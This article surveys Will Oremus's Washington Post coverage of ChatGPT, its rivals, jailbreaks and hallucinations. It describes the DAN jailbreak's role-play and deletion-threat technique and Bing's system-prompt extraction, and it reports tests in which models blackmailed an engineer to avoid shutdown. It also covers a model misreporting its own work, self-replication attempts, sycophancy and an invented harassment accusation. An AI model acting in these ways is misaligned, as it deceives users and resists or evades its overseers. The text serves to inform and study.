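# Will Oremus's Washington Post coverage of ChatGPT and the generative AI boom, 2022 to 2023

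## Oremus, the launch of ChatGPT and the race among its rivals (June 2022 to February 2023)

Will Oremus, an American journalist, was writing news analysis about technology for The Washington Post when the San Francisco company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He studied philosophy at Stanford and politics at Columbia, and began as a local reporter at the Palo Alto Daily News. According to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, he was later senior technology writer at the online magazine Slate, then wrote a weekly newsletter for OneZero, the blogging platform Medium's science and technology publication. He joined the Post in 2021. The Atlantic hired him as a technology reporter in March 2026, as Roush (2026) reported in *The Atlantic hires Oremus to cover tech*.

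Between June 2022 and June 2023, Oremus wrote or co-wrote Post articles about chatbots. They covered what the chatbots' fluency proves, which company would win, how users got around the rules, why the programs invent facts and what they cost to run. Several of these articles have more than one author and rely heavily on quoted experts, so a judgement in them may be his own, his team's or a source's.

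### How a chatbot produces text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an opening such as "The capital of France is", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During training, the procedure compares this prediction with the true next token in the text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token more probable next time. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%, so the corrections are largest where the model gave the true token a very low probability.

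The model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the computation on the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end. No step in this process looks anything up or checks whether a sentence is true.

A model with only this training continues documents. If asked a question, it may well add four more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it further to behave like an assistant. People compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second program, a reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. In the standard formula, the gap between two scores determines the expected odds, so an answer two points ahead should win about 88% of comparisons. The developers then adjust the language model towards answers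 that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This mostly changes the model's manner, so that it answers the question, keeps a civil tone and declines some requests. It becomes more accurate only to the extent that the raters can spot mistakes.

### The Turing test article

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told Oremus's colleague Nitasha Tiku that he believed the company's chatbot model LaMDA was sentient. Almost all researchers disagreed with him, as Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*.

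Oremus responded on 17 June with an article about the Turing test under his sole byline, and Oremus (2022) posted the link that day with the words "I wrote about that Google AI". In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably pick out the person. The article's thesis, given in the subheading preserved in upcarta's listing of *Google's AI passed a famous test* (2022), is that what the test "really measures is deception." A machine passes by misleading someone about what they are talking to. A company that works towards that goal is building a better impersonator, and Oremus concluded that a pass should count as "a red flag instead of an achievement."

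He shared credit for the idea. In a thread saved on the link-sharing site upcarta, he recommended a newsletter in which Kahn called the test "fundamentally about deception". He also credited Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google, with warning the company two years earlier that people might believe its AI was sentient.

In a 2024 essay in Science, *The Turing Test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that nobody had run Turing's imitation game on LaMDA. Lemoine knew he was talking to a program and had no human contestant to compare it with, so the headline was wrong to say that LaMDA had passed the test. The objection doesn't affect the claim about what the test measures, which concerns the game's design and would hold even if no machine had ever played it.

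A proper game came three years later. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes, on a split screen, with one person and one program at once, and then said which was the person. Some of the programs received only a minimal instruction to convince the interrogator. Others also received a persona, that of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The comparison group included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Over 1,023 games, interrogators took the program for the human at these rates:

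| Program | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The two GPT-4.5 rows are the best evidence for Oremus's thesis. Both rows test the same model, with the same knowledge and reasoning ability, but a paragraph of instructions on playing a persona doubled its score. Interrogators also chose it more often than the real people, which would be strange if the test measured intelligence but not if it measured disguise. Interrogators did well when they picked as the human the witness who lacked some piece of knowledge, so a program that knows too much has to feign ignorance. Jones and Bergen describe the test, among other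 things, as an exacting measure of a model's ability to deceive, and mention social engineering and misinformation as uses for that ability.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for language models, went further in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* and called the Turing test a test of human gullibility. He complained that five minutes with untrained judges is a low bar. He also wrote that ChatGPT without the persona loses to ELIZA. Only the older GPT-4o did, and by two points, which is too little to mean anything. GPT-4.5 without the persona finished ahead of ELIZA, though not by a statistically reliable margin. Gullibility cannot fully explain the results either, since the same judges identified ELIZA as a machine about three times in four. Passing requires some conversational skill, and the dispute is over what else it shows. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI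 Succeeded?*, still found some people who hold that the models passed and think, some who hold that they passed but do not think, and some who hold that they have not passed.

### The first users of ChatGPT

ChatGPT gave the public a fluent program to talk to, as Lemoine had had at Google. On 10 December 2022, ten days after the launch, Drew Harwell, Tiku and Oremus published *Stumbling with their words, some people let AI do the talking*, about people who had begun using such programs to do their writing. It opened with Ben Whittle, a pool installer and landscaper in rural England who has dyslexia and worried about his emails to clients. One client had used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to build him a tool that turned his rough notes into polite business letters.

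More than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days of its release. They had it write poems, letters, recipes and schoolwork, and some began to say it would replace Google's search engine. The Post team was less enthusiastic, reporting that the chatbot was bad at math and often confidently wrong.

This was a fair judgment of the program that month. A model that learned to continue text has probably never been trained on the product of two particular six-digit numbers, though its training text contains "7 × 8 = 56" many times, so it writes digits that merely look like an answer. The judgment did not hold for later models. In September 2026 QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score when the tier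 appeared in July 2025 had been about 5%. Astra also solved the one problem in the tier that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Much of the change came from a different kind of training. From 2024, developers rewarded models for reaching answers that a computer can check, and let them write out their working at length first. This method suits arithmetic and proofs because right answers are easy to tell from wrong ones. Most factual questions are harder to check, which is one reason models' confident factual errors have lasted longer than their bad math.

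Google is still there, and it has adopted the generative AI that some said would replace it. Within a year, according to Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world*, the company was putting AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, while its leaders and investors worried about the effect on advertising.

### Why OpenAI was ahead

By late January 2023, people in the industry were asking how a small company had beaten the one that invented much of the technology. Tiku, Gerrit De Vynck and Oremus answered on 27 January in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted. They argued that OpenAI led because it had opened its models to the public, not necessarily because its technology was better. They added that its success was now pushing Google and Meta to move faster and perhaps to brush safety concerns aside.

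Their most quotable source was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta had released a chatbot called Blenderbot three months before ChatGPT, and it had drawn little public interest. "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe," LeCun told a forum. He blamed excessive care over content, such as having Blenderbot change the subject if a user brought up religion. LeCun had an obvious interest in an explanation that did not fault Meta's engineers. His example also fits the thesis less well than it first appears to. Blenderbot came out before ChatGPT, so release cannot explain why the two were received so differently. If LeCun was right, the difference was how much each company let its chatbot say.

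Google fits better. Its researchers published the transformer, the design all of these models use, in 2017. Yet by January 2023 it had offered consumers only a limited version of LaMDA, through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Axios agreed later in the year, writing that Google's internal progress had matched or exceeded OpenAI's before ChatGPT's launch and that the company had held back because of concerns about risks and harms.

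Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, told the Post that ChatGPT's technology was not necessarily better than its rivals', but that OpenAI had spent two years using "a crowd of humans to provide feedback to GPT", such as a thumbs-down for a bad answer. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who had left Google to found the chatbot company Character.AI, said that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied such feedback.

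Riedl's account needs correcting on who ranked the answers. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in 2022, for a forerunner of ChatGPT called InstructGPT, about 40 hired contractors did the ranking, and most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers. Early release supplied realistic questions more than ratings. If the feedback worked as Riedl said, OpenAI did have the better product by January 2023 in the way users notice. "No better technology" is true, at most, of the underlying models before that training.

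The evidence for the second claim, that caution was giving way, was weaker. The reporters had interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta, some of them anonymous. One described internal memos urging Meta to speed up its approval of AI products. The New York Times was the source for the news that Google had declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews. This evidence shows pressure to move faster, but not that any product skipped a safety check, and the reporters wrote only that concerns were "potentially" at risk.

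They also openly acknowledged that safety was never the only reason for caution. Managers remembered the bad publicity from earlier releases. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after trolls got it to praise Hitler, and in November 2022 Meta pulled Galactica, a tool for summarising science, after three days of criticism. At Google, a single direct answer would also take up space that the company sells to advertisers, and might make the company liable for its content.

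Gebru, quoted near the end of the article, based her dissent on those motives. She had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until, in the article's words, "she was fired for a paper criticizing large language models". In her view, the internal critics weren't being sidelined now, because they had never had any power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." She thought Google had been slow because it had no business reason to risk its reputation until ChatGPT threatened its core business.

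Google would have sped up under either account, so the fact that it did doesn't show which is right. The article's own reporting supports Gebru's account more. Employees in the article complained that advanced systems never became products because managers feared bad publicity, and none of them described an ethics team stopping a launch. If Gebru was right, shortening the review reduced the public's protection less than the article implied, because the company's fear of embarrassment had been the real protection.

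### Bing, Bard and the race since

Google announced its chatbot Bard ten days after the article appeared, and Microsoft opened a preview of a new Bing, running on OpenAI's technology, in the same week. O'Brien (2023), in *The AP asked Bing about sports news on LeBron's big day*, reported faults in both. Bard's unveiling contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 8% that Wednesday. When the Associated Press asked Bing for the day's main sports news, it described a Super Bowl that had not yet been played and gave a final score of 31 to 28. Bing also disclosed its code name, Sydney, in the same week that a user got it to reveal its hidden instructions.

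Some of this closely matches the January article. Yusuf Mehdi, who ran Microsoft's consumer business, admitted that ChatGPT's reception had surprised him. But Microsoft had been working on the project since the previous summer, so ChatGPT sped up the launch but did not cause it. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, made Gebru's argument from the opposite side when she told analysts that a small market share left Microsoft freer to experiment.

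Google took far longer to catch up than the talk of its superior research suggested. As late as 2026, it went months without a new top model. Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had promised a major release for June, but the model most people expected never came out. When Gemini 4 Argon arrived on 30 September, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored it at 53 on the testing firm's intelligence index, equal to GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class. Bloomberg reported that some Google employees rated the model less highly, which the company disputed.

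Martindale (2026) then reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had come out narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When the public got access to it on 10 November, Franzen (2026) was already calling its benchmark results "then-industry leading" in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*. Google has caught up with its rivals, but a lead may last two weeks.

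It is harder to say whether companies still release first and study the harm afterwards, because OpenAI did both at once in the autumn of 2026. In August it paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra over the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model for that reason. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

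OpenAI then released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still rates Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Later that month the company launched a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, and replaced it after seven days.

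In the same week as that replacement, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release on safety grounds. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had got worse at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before acting. It sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

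That decision shows that competition does not always eliminate caution. OpenAI, whose launch of ChatGPT had the rest of the industry hurrying in 2023, held back a model more capable than anything it was selling. Google gave Argon first to a small group of trusted cybersecurity specialists, much as it had once kept LaMDA inside a test app, and in 2026 hardly anyone saw that as timid.

Gebru's explanation fits the episode better than the January article's. An assistant that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. The decision to delay also followed a summer of public incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so embarrassment could again hurt it financially. The delay was short. OpenAI released the next version in November and described it in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

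## The DAN jailbreak and how firmly makers control their chatbots (February 2023)

On 14 February 2023, a week after Google and Microsoft announced their search chatbots, The Washington Post published Oremus's article about a trick that got ChatGPT to ignore its rules. *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* describes a character that users asked ChatGPT to play, whose name is short for "Do Anything Now". DAN had become the standard example of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a chatbot to produce what its makers trained it to refuse.

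### A character without rules

DAN's inventor was a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker, to avoid harassment online. He had been reading a Reddit forum where people shared ways to make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or talk like a teenage "mean girl". In December 2022 he found that it would answer questions it normally declined if it was playing a character not bound by the rules. As DAN, it described Hitler as "a product of his time", blamed the CIA for the murder of John F. Kennedy and said it wanted to be a real person. It also predicted that AI would escape human control at 11:11 a.m. on 21 December 2045.

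Walker said the aim was to let ChatGPT be its "real self", but the precise minute in the forecast suggests otherwise. The model was writing what a reckless character might say, not revealing a forecast that OpenAI's rules had suppressed. DAN was as much a role as the polite assistant.

Within days, some users found that Walker's request no longer worked. They suspected OpenAI of closing the loophole, but the company declined to comment. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, had told the Post in December that OpenAI was updating the model every week, which is consistent with their suspicion but doesn't prove it. The same request can work once and fail the next time because ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, but many people noticing the same failure at once suggests that OpenAI changed something.

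The users reworded the request until it worked again and numbered the new versions. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* later compared this kind of contest to whack-a-mole and quoted the computer scientist Bo Li as saying "it's never possible to patch every hole".

In February 2023, a user called SessionGloomy posted a jailbreak prompt called DAN 5.0, which went viral. In it, SessionGloomy warned that the character would cease to exist if it kept slipping back into ChatGPT's usual manner. Users could not carry out the threat, but SessionGloomy and many others reported that ChatGPT returned to playing DAN. Oremus's evidence for this was their posts, and people are more likely to post successes than failures.

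Oremus concluded that ChatGPT was "more of a people-pleaser than a rule-follower" and that its restrictions were easier to bend than they seemed. He warned that flimsy safeguards could become dangerous as AI systems grew smarter and more influential.

### Why an empty threat worked

Oremus took his explanation from Luis Ceze, a computer science professor at the University of Washington who also ran the AI start-up OctoML. "These models aren't thinking," Ceze told him. He said they perform "a very, very complex lookup" to find the most likely next word. Oremus applied this to the death threat himself and reasoned that ChatGPT acted afraid and complied because that was a plausible response. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison explained Bing's stranger outbursts in the same way, writing in *Bing* (2023) that the model was predicting the next token after absorbing "far too much schlocky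 science fiction".

This does explain why it didn't matter that the threat was empty. The model had only the text it was given and couldn't check whether the user could delete anything. Threatened characters in stories often give in, so a threat can make the model more likely to write that it gives in, without the model feeling any fear.

But the explanation would have worked equally well if ChatGPT had dismissed the threat, since that too would have counted as the most likely continuation. Predicting the response requires knowing how training changed the probabilities, and human feedback had moved ChatGPT's far from those of ordinary text.

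"Lookup" is also misleading. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token passages, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Almost every long request is therefore new, and the model has to compute a response from general patterns.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked at some of that computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet, they found that it internally represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it wrote the first word of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green". A rhyme is a short plan, and the researchers' method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but the example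 shows that a program that predicts one word at a time can still plan how a line will end and write towards it.

Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Oremus had also written that chatbots have no self-awareness. Anthropic has since found "a limited but functional ability to introspect" in its models, though this is far from showing that a model can fear deletion.

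The best evidence on the threat itself comes from tests in which models faced a fictional shutdown and some blackmailed an engineer to prevent it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in safety training. They argue that in situations the training had not covered, Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories do. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. DAN had relied on something similar, since a new name and character took ChatGPT further from the assistant OpenAI had trained. Ceze was right that no fear was needed, but his account leaves out that the model responds according to the character it is playing, and that developers can change this.

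### The people-pleaser

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or its rules. DAN is an awkward example, because an assistant should usually play a part when asked. ChatGPT learned both to help and to refuse from human ratings, and a jailbreak puts these two habits in conflict. Oremus's contrast between pleasing people and following rules is therefore less sharp than it sounds, since following the rules also pleased the raters.

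In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to good test scores and to trials in which users liked it. This supports Oremus's claim much more strongly than a Reddit screenshot does, because the fault appeared in ordinary use and OpenAI traced it to the training.

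In the week his article appeared, however, the new Bing was arguing with users rather than trying to please them. Willison recounted that when one user tried to correct it about the year, Bing insisted that it was still 2022, called the user rude and demanded an apology. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its instructions, that its rules mattered more than not harming him. Bing, like ChatGPT, ran on OpenAI's technology, so eagerness to please must depend on how a company trains and instructs a model.

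Developers can therefore reduce it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

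### Bing's secret instructions

Oremus described a second kind of manipulation, prompt injection, which is text that tricks a chatbot into disobeying or revealing its hidden instructions. Kevin Liu, a 21-year-old on leave from Stanford who had founded a search company called Chord, got Bing to disclose its code name, Sydney, and then all its instructions, including one to keep them confidential. The chatbot could have made the text up, but Willison pointed out that several people had obtained essentially the same text in different ways.

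Chatbots are vulnerable to jailbreaks like DAN because the company's instructions and the user's message reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, and the model learns to prioritize the company's instructions only through training.

Liu told Oremus that many safeguards seemed "a little tacked-on", and that the system underneath still had its "hazardous capabilities". His own discovery is weak evidence for this, because Bing's secrecy rule was only a written instruction and reciting a document is hardly a hazardous capability. Willison theorized that Microsoft had relied on written instructions where OpenAI had used human feedback. DAN is stronger evidence for Liu's view, since it got past refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model.

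The strongest support came from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, dated 18 December 2025 in the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of malicious request, for every system they examined. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so the systems still held the hazardous knowledge. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, a user can cheaply remove the refusals. Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. The institute reports early evidence that this works, but it is unclear how precisely developers can do it.

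Researchers, even within Anthropic, still disagree about whether training can change more than a model's surface behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in their tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, it fell to about 3%. They then tried conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. This worked as well as their best set of test-like examples with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. That result lends some support to the idea behind Willison's joke about science fiction.

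Seven months later Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues had found. When they trained on near copies of their test, the test score improved but little else did. They succeeded only when they used carefully rewritten data, and they measured those successes on older models.

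OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is harder to reconcile with them. It found that training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs led to about the same scores on realistic tests as training it on documents about badly behaved ones. The studies used different models and documents, so neither result refutes the other. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, training a model on one narrow fault can change the whole character it plays, and stronger models are more susceptible. On this evidence, Liu's "tacked-on" fairly describes most safety training, with some exceptions that took a lot of work.

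### What it takes to break a chatbot now

By August 2023 companies were inviting people to do what Walker had done. Oremus visited a rehearsal at Howard University for a contest at Def Con, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, and reported on it in *Meet the hackers who are trying to make AI go rogue* (2023). Students got chatbots to expose someone's private medical information and to explain how to rob a bank. One chatbot speculated that a job candidate called Juan would have weaker interpersonal skills than one called Ben.

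Pressure did not always work. The chatbot refused to choose between job candidates by name alone, even when two contestants set a ten-minute deadline. It readily gave a false account of Justin Bieber committing murder, but called two other contestants "idiot" when they accused the actor Mark Ruffalo of stealing a pen. Howard had used Open Assistant, an open-source program that was easier to break than the commercial chatbots the hackers would face in Las Vegas.

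More than 2,000 people took part there, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. One student who took part made Oremus's people-pleaser point to NPR (2023): "by trying to be helpful, it ends up being harmful." Rumman Chowdhury, a co-organiser, argued that ordinary users would notice biased assumptions that professional security testers miss.

Such contests show that a chatbot can fail, but reveal little about how hard it is to make it fail. The UK AI Security Institute measures this by how many hours an expert needs. It tested how well two leading models, released six months apart, resisted requests about biological weapons. A tester defeated the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed over seven hours and a new method for the second. Protection is weaker outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports jailbreak times of five hours for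 biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

More capable models are not necessarily safer. In the institute's data, capability explains only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist attack (R² = 0.097). Most of the rest seems to depend on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Some of the best defences are separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of the model. Anthropic reported that a prototype of such a program withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. When the company opened a more practical version to the public in February 2025, participants defeated it within about a week. These checks still work better than the safeguards Liu had in mind, though they are even more "tacked-on".

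### Grok and the makers' own control

In December 2023 Oremus reported that Elon Musk couldn't get his own chatbot to behave as he wanted. Musk had accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie" and promised a chatbot without what he saw as its liberal bias. His company xAI released Grok to paying subscribers of his social network X on 8 December. Two weeks later, *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned* reported that conservatives were complaining about Grok's responses that trans women are women and that vaccines do not cause autism. This time the Post ran its own tests and got the same responses.

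Musk blamed the internet text xAI had trained Grok on. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, had found that Grok and ChatGPT scored broadly alike on political tests, and he suspected that similar training text was the reason. Musk promised to move Grok "closer to politically neutral". Oremus asked whether that would mean deliberately skewing its answers, as Musk had accused OpenAI of doing, and got no reply.

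In July 2025 xAI added a line to the instructions that precede every Grok conversation, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, as PolitiFact reported, and calling itself "MechaHitler". The new instruction appeared to be the cause, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and xAI removed it. The company later also blamed instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was replying to, which would make people-pleasing part of the cause.

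The New York Times measured the longer-term effect by asking successive versions of Grok questions from an ideology survey. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right and about a third to the left. Musk could clearly influence his chatbot, but not precisely. A few lines of text had changed its character as drastically as Walker's had changed ChatGPT's.

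### Near dangers and paper clips

To illustrate the danger of flimsy safeguards, Oremus cited a system that pharmaceutical researchers used to find medicines, which could also discover "lethal new bioweapons". The system had designed toxic chemicals, including the nerve agent VX, rather than biological weapons. It also had no safeguards to bypass, so the example shows that AI can be dangerous but not that jailbreaks are dangerous.

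The UK AI Security Institute has since found that people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus with leading models than with only the internet, though such a plan is still well short of a weapon. In July 2026 the OECD's AI incident monitor carried a machine-written summary, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), of reports that users had got such instructions from ChatGPT and other chatbots despite the safeguards.

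Oremus separated such risks from "far-fetched hypothetical dangers", such as the thought experiment in which a powerful AI, told to make as many paper clips as possible, destroys the world. "Far-fetched" was a fair description of that danger from ChatGPT in 2023, but the thought experiment is meant to show that a system may pursue a goal in ways its makers never intended, and that has become a practical concern. In August 2023, Oremus told Post Reports (2023) that even the technology's creators were warning it "could go wrong in very disturbing ways".

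The UK AI Security Institute says many experts take the possibility of a catastrophic loss of control over AI seriously. In its simplified tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though the institute found no model attempting this unprompted. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

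A year later Lindsey listed things Claude and other systems had already done, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. None of these came close to ending the world. But while DAN broke the rules because a user asked it to, Anthropic's *Alignment* page now lists a report, dated 9 October 2026, on actions nobody intended Claude to take.

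## Invented facts and machine-written books (April and May 2023)

In late March 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotes from newspaper articles. ChatGPT gave five, but three appeared to be false. One of those three said that a former student had accused Jonathan Turley, whom it described as a Georgetown University professor, of making sexual comments and trying to touch her on a law school trip to Alaska. It quoted a purported Washington Post article dated 21 March 2018.

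Turley is a real law professor, but he teaches at George Washington University. The trip never took place, Turley said no student had ever accused him, and the Post could find no such article. Pranshu Verma and Oremus reported the case on 5 April in The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023). Researchers call such output a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, often with invented details or sources.

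### How the accusation reached Bing

ChatGPT answered Volokh without searching the web. Volokh emailed Turley, who described the episode in USA Today on 3 April. Turley had to repeat the accusation to deny it, so USA Today's site now carried a page with his name next to the words "sexually harassing my students".

On the Tuesday and Wednesday, Verma and Oremus put Volokh's exact question to ChatGPT and Bing. The free version of ChatGPT declined to answer. Bing, which ran on OpenAI's newer model GPT-4, first searched the web and gave the model text from the pages it found along with the question. It repeated the accusation and listed Turley's op-ed among its sources, but left out his denial. The search was supposed to keep the model closer to the facts, but here it probably supplied the false claim.

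The reporters wrote only that the coverage "appears to have led" Bing to the error, and they were right to be careful. GPT-4 was probably trained on much of the same text as the model Volokh used, so it could have produced the story without the op-ed. Ruling that out would have required repeating the question with the op-ed hidden. Still, the op-ed is the more likely source because Bing cited it.

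### Why models invent sources

Verma and Oremus blamed next-word prediction, which has no reliable check for truth. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told them that a journalist had contacted her after ChatGPT recommended her work and gave an article title, a date and quotes, all of them fake. She calls such references "hallucitations".

Citations are easy to fake because their form is regular. The details about Turley also look recombined from real ones. The Post had mentioned him on 25 March 2018, four days after the date of the nonexistent article, in a story about his former student Michael Avenatti, who was then representing the adult-film actress Stormy Daniels. A model trained on text linking Turley, a former student, a sex scandal and the Post could combine them into a false accusation. This is a guess, since nobody has traced the computation, but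 it would explain why the accusation was so specific.

Joe Patrice objected in Above the Law's *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him* that Volokh's prompt had invited the error. If a user demands five examples, Patrice wrote, "it's going to come up with five", true or not. He is partly right, because the quota encouraged padding. But people often ask for a set number of examples, and a research assistant who could find only two would be expected to say so. Patrice also wondered how many searches Volokh had run before he got a false result. That is a good question, because a single case shows that an error can happen but not how often.

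Training can discourage models from answering "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would be better only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

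### Who answers for a chatbot's words

Turley had no editor to ask for a correction. OpenAI eventually handled such cases with a crude filter on names. In late 2024, users found that certain names, including Turley's, made ChatGPT stop in the middle of an answer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 506* links this episode to his case. Developers can't simply delete one falsehood from a model's parameters, and a filter on a name also blocks true statements about the person.

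Section 230, a US law, shields online services from liability for content that others supply, such as users' comments. The experts Verma and Oremus interviewed did not know whether it covers what a company's own chatbot writes. Turley's case suggests that the law would fit chatbots poorly, because no third party had supplied the quote in ChatGPT's answer. Bing had a third party's text to work from, but that text contradicted Bing's answer.

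The reporters also noted that a libel claim would probably need someone who had believed the false statement and acted on it. Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, had no such person when he sued OpenAI over a ChatGPT response to a journalist that described him as accused of fraud and embezzlement. The journalist had only asked for a summary of the complaint in an unrelated lawsuit, according to Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025), so Patrice's objection about loaded prompts doesn't apply.

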